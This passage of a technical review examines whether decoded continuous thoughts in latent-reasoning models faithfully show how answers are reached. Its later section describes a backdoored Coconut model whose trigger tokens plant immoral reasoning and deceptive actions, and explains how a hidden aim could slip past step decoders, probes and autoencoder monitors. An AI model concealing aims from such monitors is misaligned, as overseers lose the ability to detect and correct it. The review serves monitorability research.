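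A swap replaces everything in the thoughts, including any finished answer, so the team also tested whether later thoughts depend on earlier ones. While CALR generated its blocks, they replaced the earlier blocks it was building on with zeros. Accuracy fell from 63.8% to 38.7%. The same change had no effect on the version trained to generate all its thoughts at once.

Their most informative experiment substitutes a single intermediate result. In the baker's problem, it would work like this:

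1. The original problem has 6 trays of 8 rolls, and the baker sells 20. The first result is 48 and the answer is 28.
2. A second problem has 7 trays of 8 rolls, and the baker sells 28. The first result is 56, but the answer is again 28.
3. While CALR works on the original problem, the researchers replace its second block of thoughts with the second block from the other problem. The model then generates its third and fourth blocks again.
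4. If the later thoughts use the substituted result, the answer should be 56−20=36, which is not the answer to either problem.

The model gave the expected new answer in 75% of cases in one set of 120 problems and 80% in another. Copying a finished answer can't explain this, because both original problems have the same final answer. When the second problem had the same intermediate result but a different final answer, the model kept its original answer in 87.5% and 82.5% of cases.

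The effect passes through the later thoughts. When the team changed the second block only in the reader's input and left the later blocks unchanged, the expected answer appeared in 0.8% of cases. The reader apparently takes the answer from the last blocks, and the intermediate result matters because the producer used it to generate those blocks.

This experiment comes closest so far to showing a faithful reading of trained decodable thoughts. But the researchers swapped a whole block, which may differ from the original in more than the one number, and they checked the answers without decoding the new thoughts. The results don't show whether the decoder would print 56−20=36 when the model answers 36.

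## FLaRe: testing whether the answer follows the decoded reasoning

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) presents FLaRe (Flow-based Latent Reasoning), a method that produces thoughts a separate decoder can write out as equations. The researchers gave each model the thought it had produced for a slightly different question, and recorded whether the decoded text and the answer changed to match. The CALR team also changed a model's thoughts and checked its answers, but did not decode the changed thoughts.

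### From noise to a decodable thought

FLaRe builds on the design of *LaDiR* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which gives each sentence of the reasoning its own block of vectors. In one example from *LaDiR*, Billy sells DVDs to eight customers. Three buy one each, two buy two each and three buy none. The blocks decode into sentences that give 3, 4 and 0 DVDs and then a total of 7. *LaDiR*'s evidence that the thoughts are interpretable consists of decoded examples like this one.

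FLaRe puts the whole solution into a single thought of eight vectors, with 512 numbers in each. The system works as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the equations of a written solution into eight vectors, called a code, and a decoder learns to write the equations back from the code. The two together form an autoencoder.
2. A flow model, which is a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, learns to turn random noise into such a code when it is given the question.
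3. For a new question, the flow model starts from pure noise and moves it towards a code in 20 small steps. The result is the thought.
4. The same flow model writes the answer from the question and the thought.

The decoding loss is part of the autoencoder's training objective:

autoencoder loss = −log q(equations | code) − log q(explanation | code, question) + β × KL

The explanation is the same solution in full sentences. The decoder receives the question when it generates the explanation, because the equations leave out names and units. KL measures how far the codes differ from a standard normal distribution, and its weight β is only 0.00001. The tests below use the equations, which the decoder generates without the question.

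To train the flow model, Ouali and colleagues mix each code z with noise ε to get (1−t)ε + tz, where t ranges from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished code). The model learns to predict the difference z − ε from the mixture and the question. At test time, each of the 20 steps adds a twentieth of the predicted difference.

As in DLR, the decoding loss first shapes the codes, and the reasoning model then learns to produce them. The answer loss, −log p(answer | question, thought), is always conditioned on the question, so FLaRe's training allows a model whose answers don't depend on its thoughts, for the reason given in the previous section.

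There are two ways to get an answer from a finished thought. In the direct reading, the flow model writes the answer, as it does in normal use. In the decoded reading, the decoder writes the equations from the thought alone, and the last number counts as the answer.

### Good reconstruction does not make good thoughts

Ouali and colleagues trained 66 autoencoders with different settings, and a flow model on the codes of each. How exactly an autoencoder reproduced written solutions was only weakly correlated with decoded accuracy (−0.12). The table shows four of these settings, with all figures in percent.

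| Autoencoder | Solutions reproduced exactly | Direct accuracy | Decoded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 vectors | 96.8 | 47.1 | 53.2 |
| 16 vectors | 98.6 | 39.7 | 45.3 |
| 32 vectors | 99.4 | 25.4 | 32.3 |
| 8 vectors, no corruption in training | 99.8 | 43.8 | 49.4 |

A larger code preserves more detail, which the flow model has to generate from the question. Corruption also makes the flow model's task easier. During training, Ouali and colleagues replace 30% of the encoder's input tokens with random ones and add noise to half of the codes, while still training the decoder to write the clean solution. Neighbouring codes then decode into the same text, so the flow model only has to generate a code close to the correct one.

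Nearly all the listed reconstruction scores are above 93%, so the correlation mostly describes differences between good autoencoders. The clearest exception is an autoencoder that encoded full sentences instead of equations. It reproduced only 43.8% of the sentences exactly, and its flow model was less accurate than the three flow models that used equations in the same comparison.

These choices make the thoughts harder to read accurately. A decoder that learns to write clean solutions from damaged codes also learns to repair mistakes, so its text can look more orderly than the thought behind it. The best decoder was also three times the size of the flow model. Ouali and colleagues suggest that a strong decoder lets the encoder leave out details that the decoder can recover. An overseer could not tell these recovered details from those the thought contained.

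### Two readings of one thought

Ouali and colleagues call the training described so far stage 1. After it, the full recipe reached 55.3% on GSM8K in the direct reading and 61.3% in the decoded reading. Stage 2 trains the model on its own thoughts, using 100,000 new questions with answers but no worked solutions. The model produces eight thoughts per question, and the decoder writes each one out. If the last number in the text is correct, the encoder turns the text back into a code, which becomes a new target for the flow model. A second loss trains the model to give the correct answer from a newly generated thought, and its gradient flows back through every step that produced the thought.

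Stage 2 raised direct accuracy to 59.1% and decoded accuracy to 62.6%. CODI gets 55.6% with a model of the same size, and written reasoning gets 62.5%. However, FLaRe had the new questions and 216,000 additional solutions to the old ones as extra training data.

Ouali and colleagues attribute the remaining 3.5-point gap to slight differences between generated thoughts and clean codes. The decoder writes one token at a time and can turn an imprecise thought into a well-formed solution, while the flow model has to answer from the thought as it is. Like SIM-CoT's decoder, this one may do some of the arithmetic as it writes.

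A small gap does not mean that the two readings agree on individual questions, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. The gap also depends heavily on how many steps the model takes from noise to thought:

| Steps | Stage 1, direct | Stage 1, decoded | Stage 2, direct | Stage 2, decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.3 | 40.6 | 56.7 | 36.6 |
| 20 | 55.3 | 61.3 | 59.1 | 62.6 |

With a single step, the stage 2 model answers at least 20% of the questions correctly even though the decoded text ends in a wrong number. Ouali and colleagues attribute this to stage 1, where the model learned to answer from rough, one-step thoughts. The correct answers may depend on content that the decoder can't yet read, or they may come from the question. Either way, the decoded text doesn't reliably show how the model reached them.

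This matters in practice because most of FLaRe's speed comes from taking few steps. The paper's headline result is that FLaRe reaches 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning in a quarter of the time. It does so with two steps, scoring 57.4% in 68 milliseconds, while the comparison model for written reasoning scored 59.3% in 267 milliseconds. Ouali and colleagues report 62.5% for written reasoning elsewhere, and FLaRe would reach 92% of that figure. Reading the thoughts is also slow. Taking all 20 steps and decoding the result takes 959 milliseconds per question, more than three times as long as writing the reasoning out.

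### The twin-question test

To measure reliance, Ouali and colleagues built a twin for each of 824 test questions by changing one number. In one question, Ann is 9 and her brother is twice as old, and the model has to work out his age in 3 years. In the twin, Ann is 8.

| | Equations | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 9×2=18, 18+3=21 | 21 |
| Twin | 8×2=16, 16+3=19 | 19 |

The researchers first run the model on the twin and save the thought it produces. They then run the model on the original question, replacing its own thought with the saved one. The question leads to 21, and the saved thought leads to 19. If the model answers 19, its answer follows the thought, and if it answers 21, it has kept the original answer.

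Following a thought leads a model to the right answer only if the thought is correct. Ouali and colleagues therefore also report how often the answer follows the thought on "clean" pairs, where the model solves both questions without intervention. The table gives percentages of pairs. PCCoT is a method related to CODI that refines all its thoughts together over several rounds.

| Model | Follows the thought | Follows, clean pairs only | Keeps the original answer | Neither |
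|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.2 | 99.9 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| FLaRe, stage 1 | 39.7 | 91.4 | 8.7 | 51.6 |
| FLaRe, stage 2 | 37.3 | 76.1 | 15.0 | 47.7 |
| CODI | 31.8 | 68.4 | 19.8 | 48.4 |
| PCCoT | 27.7 | 62.3 | 20.8 | 51.6 |
| Coconut | 7.3 | 19.2 | 29.5 | 63.2 |

The score for written reasoning is not directly comparable with the others in the first column, because that model received the correct equations for the twin, including the final answer, while the latent models received their own thoughts, which were often wrong. In at least 96% of the cases where FLaRe gave neither answer, it had also failed to solve the twin by itself. The clean pairs allow a fairer comparison, although each model has its own set of them.

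On those pairs, FLaRe's answers depend strongly on its thoughts, especially after stage 1. But the stage 2 model scores only about eight points higher than CODI, which has no decoding loss, so a model can evidently learn to rely on its thoughts without being trained to make them decodable. Coconut's low score is harder to interpret because the model solves only 36% of GSM8K and gave neither answer on most pairs.

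### Why following fell as accuracy rose

Between the two stages, FLaRe's direct accuracy rose by 3.8 points, while the share of clean pairs on which the answer followed the thought fell by 15 points. Across all 824 pairs, the model kept its original answer on 124, up from 72.

Jin and colleagues saw accuracy rise and responsiveness fall during Coconut's training, but they had edited the question, so a model that followed the edit gave the right answer. The twin test leaves the question unchanged, so a model that follows the thought answers it incorrectly. Training for accuracy could therefore lower the twin-test score by teaching the model to detect thoughts that don't fit the question.

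The deletion and swap results support this explanation. Ouali and colleagues replaced each model's thoughts in several ways and measured accuracy on GSM8K, in percent:

| Thought the model receives | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 55.3 | 59.1 |
| The average thought | 47.4 | 47.3 |
| None | 40.6 | 39.3 |
| Its thought on another question | 5.9 | 21.6 |

Both models score about 47% with the average thought, which contains nothing about the particular question. Using a model's own thought instead raises accuracy by 8 points in stage 1 and 12 in stage 2. So the thoughts contribute more to correct answers after self-training, but a wrong thought lowers accuracy less. Both models can also solve many problems from the question alone, which explains why the stage 2 model keeps about two thirds of its accuracy when the thoughts are deleted.

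The second loss in stage 2 could produce this pattern, because it rewards the correct answer whatever the freshly generated thought contains. When the thought is wrong, the model can lower the loss either by improving the thought or by overriding it and answering from the question. This loss also accounts for the gain in accuracy, since direct accuracy stays at 55.1% without it. Ouali and colleagues did not run the twin test on the version trained without this loss, so the cause of the fall remains uncertain.

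A model that overrides bad thoughts is better for users but harder to oversee, because the decoded text becomes a poorer guide to the answer when it contains a mistake. Hiding the question during part of stage 2, as the CALR team did when training their model, might preserve the model's reliance on its thoughts, though it could reduce accuracy somewhat.

### Reading and following together

The twin test shows whether the answer depends on the thought, but it does not use the decoder. Ouali and colleagues therefore repeated it on the pairs where the changed number affects an intermediate result, as Ann's age does. They decoded the injected thought and checked whether the text contained the twin's values, such as 16 instead of 18, and whether the answer also matched the twin's.

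The last column of the table is an added calculation. It multiplies the first two percentages to give the share of pairs that would pass both checks if the decoded text and the answer were independent.

| Model | Text shows the twin's values | Answer is the twin's | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe, stage 1 | 81.0 | 44.1 | 40.5 | 35.7 |
| FLaRe, stage 2 | 81.5 | 44.1 | 41.8 | 35.9 |
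| CODI | 24.8 | 40.3 | 16.1 | 10.0 |
| PCCoT | 32.7 | 34.9 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Coconut | 44.7 | 8.9 | 6.4 | 4.0 |

FLaRe passes both checks on about 41% of pairs, compared with 6% to 16% for the other methods. When FLaRe's answer follows the twin, its decoded text shows the twin's values more than 90% of the time. For CODI and PCCoT, this happens only about 40% of the time, so the decoded text would not explain most of their changed answers.

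The joint score is weaker evidence of faithful reading than it appears. Most of it would arise even if the text and the answer were unrelated, because the text is usually right about the twin. The remaining five or six points could come from differences in difficulty, since both the text and the answer are more likely to be correct on an easy twin.

FLaRe's lead over CODI also comes almost entirely from the first column. The two methods follow the twin about equally often, 44% against 40%, but the text shows the twin's values far more often for FLaRe. This last measurement differed between models, because the researchers read FLaRe's thoughts with a trained 3-billion-parameter decoder but read the other models' thoughts through the output layer, looking only at the top-ranked word.

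A trained network can extract a good deal of information from CODI's thoughts. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, trained a small network to judge whether a given number appears in the reference solution to a problem. It received CODI's thoughts but not the question, and was right 76% of the time for the GPT-2 version and 74% for the Llama version, where guessing would give 50%. It also picked the model's eventual answer from four candidates 76% of the time for the GPT-2 version and 72% for the Llama version.

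A linear probe, the simplest kind of trained reader, did no better than chance at predicting whether a number appears in the solution, probably because it scores the thought and the number separately and can't check whether they match. The results from these readers make it likely that FLaRe's advantage would shrink if CODI had its own decoder. They don't measure how much the output layer misses, because none of the readers is the output layer.

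A fairer comparison would train a decoder of the same size on CODI's frozen thoughts and repeat the joint test. It would also include methods such as SIM-CoT, which already have a decoder.

On about 40% of pairs, FLaRe's decoded text shows a value from the twin, but the model's answer is not the twin's. Ouali and colleagues say this is mostly because the thought goes wrong at a later step. If the text is faithful, it should show that mistake too, and its last number should match the model's wrong answer. They do not report how often the two match, although checking would require only the decoded text and the answers.

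### Separating the answer from its derivation

FLaRe largely meets both of *CALR*'s requirements, since its answers depend on its thoughts and the thoughts often decode into correct solutions. But a thought could hold the derivation in one part and a finished answer in another, as in the example of John's books. Swapping in the twin's thought replaces both parts, so a model that only copies the finished answer would pass the joint test without using the derivation.

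FLaRe's training gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. As in SIM-CoT, the last equation contains the final answer, so the code can hold the answer as well as the steps. Stage 2 keeps any thought whose decoded text ends in the right number, even if the earlier equations are wrong. The loss that improves the answers also has no term to keep the answer in a part of the thought the decoder can read.

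An experiment to settle the matter would have to change the derivation and the answer separately. FLaRe is well suited to this because its encoder can turn any written equations into a code, including equations that a researcher has edited by hand. The difference between two codes then gives an edit for the model's own thought:

edited thought = model's thought + code of edited equations − code of original equations

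This does not change anything in the thought that the equations do not describe. The question stays the same, with Ann aged 9. The table shows the expected answer from each of three kinds of model.

| Edited equations | Works from the steps | Copies the last number | Uses something the decoder can't read, or the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×2=16, 16+3=19 | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| 8×2=16, 16+3=21 | 19 | 21 | 21 |
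| 9×2=18, 18+3=19 | 21 | 19 | 21 |

Each kind of model produces a different pattern over the three edits. The ordinary twin test can then separate two cases in the last column. If a model answers 21 after all three edits but 19 when it receives the twin's whole thought, it is using a part of the thought that the decoder can't read. If it answers 21 in the twin test too, it is using the question.

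The second and third edits contain a false equation. Because the autoencoder learned to reconstruct clean solutions from corrupted input, it may turn 16+3=21 back into 16+3=19. The researchers would have to decode each edited thought and keep only those that still show the intended equations. They could also avoid false equations by encoding 8×2=16 alone. An answer of 19 would then suggest that the model continued from that step, an answer of 16 that it copied the last number, and an answer of 21 that it ignored the edit. But the encoder was trained only on complete solutions, so its encoding of a single equation might be unusual in other ways. Random edits of the same size would show how much of any effect comes from disturbing the thought.

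Related experiments suggest that such edits can work. Aswal and colleagues edited directions within Coconut's and CODI's thoughts, though without knowing what those directions represent. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) used pairs of problems that differed in an intermediate result, and replaced one thought at a time with a thought from the other problem. Replacing the first thought changed the answer to the other problem's in 80.1% of cases, while replacing the fifth did so in 0.5%. The intermediate result therefore affected the answer through the early thoughts. This approach would suit LaDiR better than FLaRe, because LaDiR gives each sentence its own block, while FLaRe's eight vectors do not correspond to separate steps.

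The closest precedent for the proposed edit is an experiment on written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 in one multiplication, and the model then wrote 8493×7=59471 instead of 59451. When the problem involved multiplying by 1, however, the model ignored a changed digit and copied the number. A model may ignore a step it can easily do without, even if it relies on its steps elsewhere. Ann's problem is probably easy enough for this to happen, so longer problems would give a clearer result.

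## Hidden aims in continuous thoughts: what a step decoder can leave out

A thought can hold information that its decoded step leaves out, even when the step is accurate and the answer depends on it. Suppose the thought that decodes as 3×400=1200 also records whether the question looks like part of a test. The model uses the 1200 to answer and the record to decide whether to recommend a paid product afterwards. Changing the 1200 to 1500 would change the answer as expected, so the reading would pass even the edit tests proposed for FLaRe. A reading is complete only if it includes everything in the thought that can affect what the model does.

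### What the decoding loss leaves free

Suppose a thought consists of a part s, which the decoder reads, and a remainder e, which it ignores. The decoding loss is the same for every value of e, and the answer loss penalises e only if it makes the answers in training worse. Even a decoder that could detect e would learn to leave it out of its output, because giving probability to words outside the label raises the loss. For example, a decoder trained on GSM8K-Aug learns to write equations whatever else the thought contains.

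Concept bottleneck models, a type of image classifier, have the same weakness. Each part of their internal representation is trained to predict one named property of the picture. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a part could encode the entire picture and still predict its property perfectly. Unlabelled content can persist even when nothing rewards it. In one experiment, the task was to name an object's shape, and the labels left out its orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. The representation still removed about 21% of the uncertainty about orientation, compared with 43% in a network trained without any labelled properties.

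Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found a similar limit in a language model with 160 million parameters. Small classifiers, trained alongside the model, kept a chosen set of words decodable from one of its ordinary hidden states. With 64 chosen words, newly trained probes for these words scored at least 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, while probes on a control model scored about 0.8. For words outside the set, probes did no better than on the control in any of eight runs. Dingeto also found that altering the hidden state barely changed the model's behaviour, so the model made little use of the chosen words even though probes could read them.

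The two studies suggest that training a model to keep some content readable does little to keep the rest readable, though neither involves continuous thoughts or a concealed aim.

### Room for more than one step

A thought in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model has 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits each, its nominal size is far larger than a written step needs:

thought = 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits

ten-token step = 10 × log₂ 128,256 ≈ 170 bits

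The second figure is a maximum that assumes every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. The step would take up about half a percent of the thought's capacity. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a vector of this size could in theory hold about 1,931 tokens.

They measured usable capacity separately from storage. They froze the Llama model and, for each text, searched for a single input vector from which the model could reproduce it. The model could reproduce book passages of up to 512 tokens almost perfectly. The vector supplied about 2,120 bits of the information needed to do this, or 6% of its nominal size, and the model's ability to predict English text supplied the rest.

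That is still about 12 times what the step needs, but the search optimised each vector individually, which a model doesn't do when it produces a thought. Kuratov and colleagues note that trained encoders, which produce their vectors directly, rarely compress losslessly by more than a factor of ten. Ten tokens per vector is about the length of one step, so a thought may have much less spare room than calculated.

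A hidden aim may not need much capacity, though, since whether to deceive the user can be encoded in a single bit. The calculation shows that such content could fit but gives no evidence that it is there. Chen and colleagues point out that the extra capacity of latent states may also hold noise or spurious correlations.

### A planted aim in a Coconut model

*Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) tests whether a detector can find misaligned reasoning in continuous thoughts when the model's output gives no sign of it. For each of 12,000 short social scenarios, GPT-4o wrote one moral and one immoral line of reasoning. In one scenario, Jack has never repaid $10,000 that a friend lent him. The moral reasoning is about repaying the friend, and the immoral reasoning is about claiming to have given the money to charity.

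Ramjee trained GPT-2 in Coconut's stages on 10,000 of the scenarios. Two trigger tokens in the prompt determined which reasoning and action the model learned. With the arming trigger, the reasoning was immoral, but the action was immoral only if the release trigger was also present. The last column shows how often the finished model chose a moral action on 1,000 new scenarios, as judged by GPT-4o.

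| Trigger | Share of training data | Reasoning | Action | Moral actions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | moral | moral | 94.2% |
| Arming | 20% | immoral | moral | 91.7% |
| Release | 20% | moral | moral | 93.8% |
| Both | 20% | immoral | immoral | 12.4% |

The model had no decoding loss or step decoder. The detector was a set of six linear probes, one for each thought the model produced in the test. Each probe learned to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger, two groups for which the model's actions differ. It was then tested on distinguishing prompts with only the arming trigger from prompts with neither trigger, two groups for which the actions are nearly always moral.

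The probe on the first thought was 89.4% accurate, and accuracy fell steadily to 58.3% on the sixth, where guessing would give 50%. Ramjee concludes that the model plans something immoral and then suppresses it, and that monitors should therefore read the earliest thoughts. The size of the fall is uncertain because the counts of right and wrong classifications in the paper's appendix give 74.0% for the sixth thought.

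The probe can't succeed by detecting the release trigger, because both training groups contain it. But the arming trigger distinguishes the two groups in both the training and test data, so the probe may have learned to detect traces of that token instead of immoral reasoning. The release trigger alone left the thoughts almost unchanged, which counts against the simplest version of this objection, that any extra token shifts the thoughts. However, the model had learned that this trigger means nothing on its own. A better control would add a third trigger that changes the reasoning harmlessly, for example by making it more formal, and check that the probe doesn't respond to it.

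It is also unclear how much the immoral actions depend on the thoughts. Both triggers are still in the context when the model writes the action, so it could respond to them directly. With two thoughts instead of six, the share of moral actions under both triggers rose from 12.4% to 43.7%. This suggests the thoughts contribute, although the shorter format may have had its own effect. Ramjee does not report a thought swap, which would test this directly.

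The probes transferred to new scenarios, but only within the same dataset, model and pair of triggers. The results don't show that the probes would find a different aim, or one that nobody had planted, and they aren't direct evidence about step decoders. To test whether decoded text is complete, one could add a step decoder to this model and train it with the moral reasoning as the label in every case. If the decoder printed moral reasoning for armed prompts while a probe could still identify those prompts, the decoded text would omit something the thoughts contain.

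### Detectors and open-ended readers

The hint experiment by Ferreira and colleagues is the closest test on a model with a decoding loss, because SIM-CoT's labels never mention hints. A probe on the model's activations detected the hints' influence more consistently than the decoded text showed it, so the model held information that its decoded steps left out. The probe read the answer position, so the thoughts themselves may not have held that information.

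A detector of this kind needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. Ferreira and colleagues could label their examples by running each question again without the hint, but nobody can rerun a model without an aim they don't know about. Their monitors mostly performed about as well on a new set of arithmetic problems but did worse on a new set of commonsense questions. A step decoder trained on benign arithmetic is no better prepared to reveal harmful aims, since its training contains no examples of them either.

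Detectors also raise false alarms. Ramjee's probe on the first thought flagged 94 of 1,000 harmless cases and missed 113 of 1,000 armed ones. If one case in a thousand were armed, 10,000 cases would produce about 9 correct alarms and 939 false ones. A probe can also become less reliable as its model changes. In Dingeto's experiments, probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, although a simple correction that needed no labels restored them.

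Natural language autoencoders avoid the need for labelled examples of a particular aim. As *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them, one network writes a short text about an activation, and a second network tries to rebuild the activation from that text:

loss = 1 − similarity(rebuilt activation, original activation)

Unlike a decoding loss, this loss penalises omissions. A related tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about an activation, so what it reports depends on someone asking the right question.

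*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides some evidence that the approach reveals things a model doesn't report. Its experiments used English essays by native speakers of nine languages. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B identified the writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the essay itself.

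But the penalty for leaving out a small detail can be tiny. In Ramjee's model, the first thoughts with and without the arming trigger had an average similarity of 0.995. Describing an armed thought as an ordinary one would therefore add only about 0.005 to the loss, if the ordinary thought were reconstructed perfectly. Dingeto tested a published autoencoder by changing one claim at a time in its descriptions. The reconstructions were good overall, but only about 2% of the claims made a detectable difference. The test probably misses some claims that matter, so the true share may be higher. Dingeto's experiments used ordinary activations, and continuous thoughts may be easier or harder to describe.

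### Smaller or noisier thoughts

Another approach is to leave less room for unlabelled content. If a thought can carry C bits and the decoder needs S of them to recover the step, at most C − S bits remain for anything else. But steps vary in length and predictability, so a limit high enough for the longest step leaves spare bits in the others, and a single bit may be enough to encode an aim.

*GRIP* (2026), a method for grounded reasoning, shows how tight such a limit can be. It passes information through four numbers with added noise, which leaves about 2 to 4 bits per step. That is too little for most equations, so its decoder also receives the question and the earlier steps and can write much of its text from those. However, 2 bits are enough to encode a yes-or-no decision. *GRIP* was not designed as a defence against hidden aims, and its capacity calculation does not test whether it would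 work as one.

A more selective approach penalises only the content that the label doesn't explain. Almudévar and colleagues train an extra network to predict the representation from the label and penalise the difference. In the experiment with shapes, a weak penalty cut the retained information about unlabelled colours from 18.1% to 2.5% without reducing accuracy. The strongest penalty removed all of it, but accuracy fell from 100% to 30.1%. On ordinary photographs, even the strongest penalty only reduced the retained information from 18.5% to 17.6%.

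The equivalent for continuous thoughts would be to predict each thought from its written step. CoLT's backward loss is similar because it compares thoughts with vectors computed from the text, but Hu and colleagues did not measure whether it removes content that isn't in the text.

Noise is simpler to add, but it can damage the reasoning before it removes a hidden aim. A number such as 1200 needs a fairly precise representation, while a model can store a yes-or-no flag as a large shift that survives a lot of noise. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that small amounts of noise did not change the accuracy of written reasoning, because choosing a token discards small errors. Latent reasoning began to lose accuracy at the smallest amounts, and lost more on GSM8K than on ProsQA. Training with noise, which FLaRe did for a different purpose, may reduce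 this loss of accuracy.

The most direct evidence comes from *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026). Adding noise did not remove a planted behaviour from a Coconut model. Probes trained on labelled examples detected such behaviour in both Coconut and SIM-CoT models, but detectors without labelled examples were close to chance. None of these studies limits the size of thoughts trained with a decoding loss and then looks for unlabelled content. Even a successful limit would apply only to information that passes through the thoughts, and the DLR copy's answers largely bypassed its codes.

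A first test could use harmless information that the equations leave out, such as the name of the person in an arithmetic problem. Researchers could train a probe to recover the name from SIM-CoT's thoughts, then retrain the model with smaller or noisier thoughts and fit a new probe. If the new probe could not recover the name but the equations still decoded correctly, shrinking the thoughts or adding noise would have removed some unlabelled content, though a one-bit flag could still remain.
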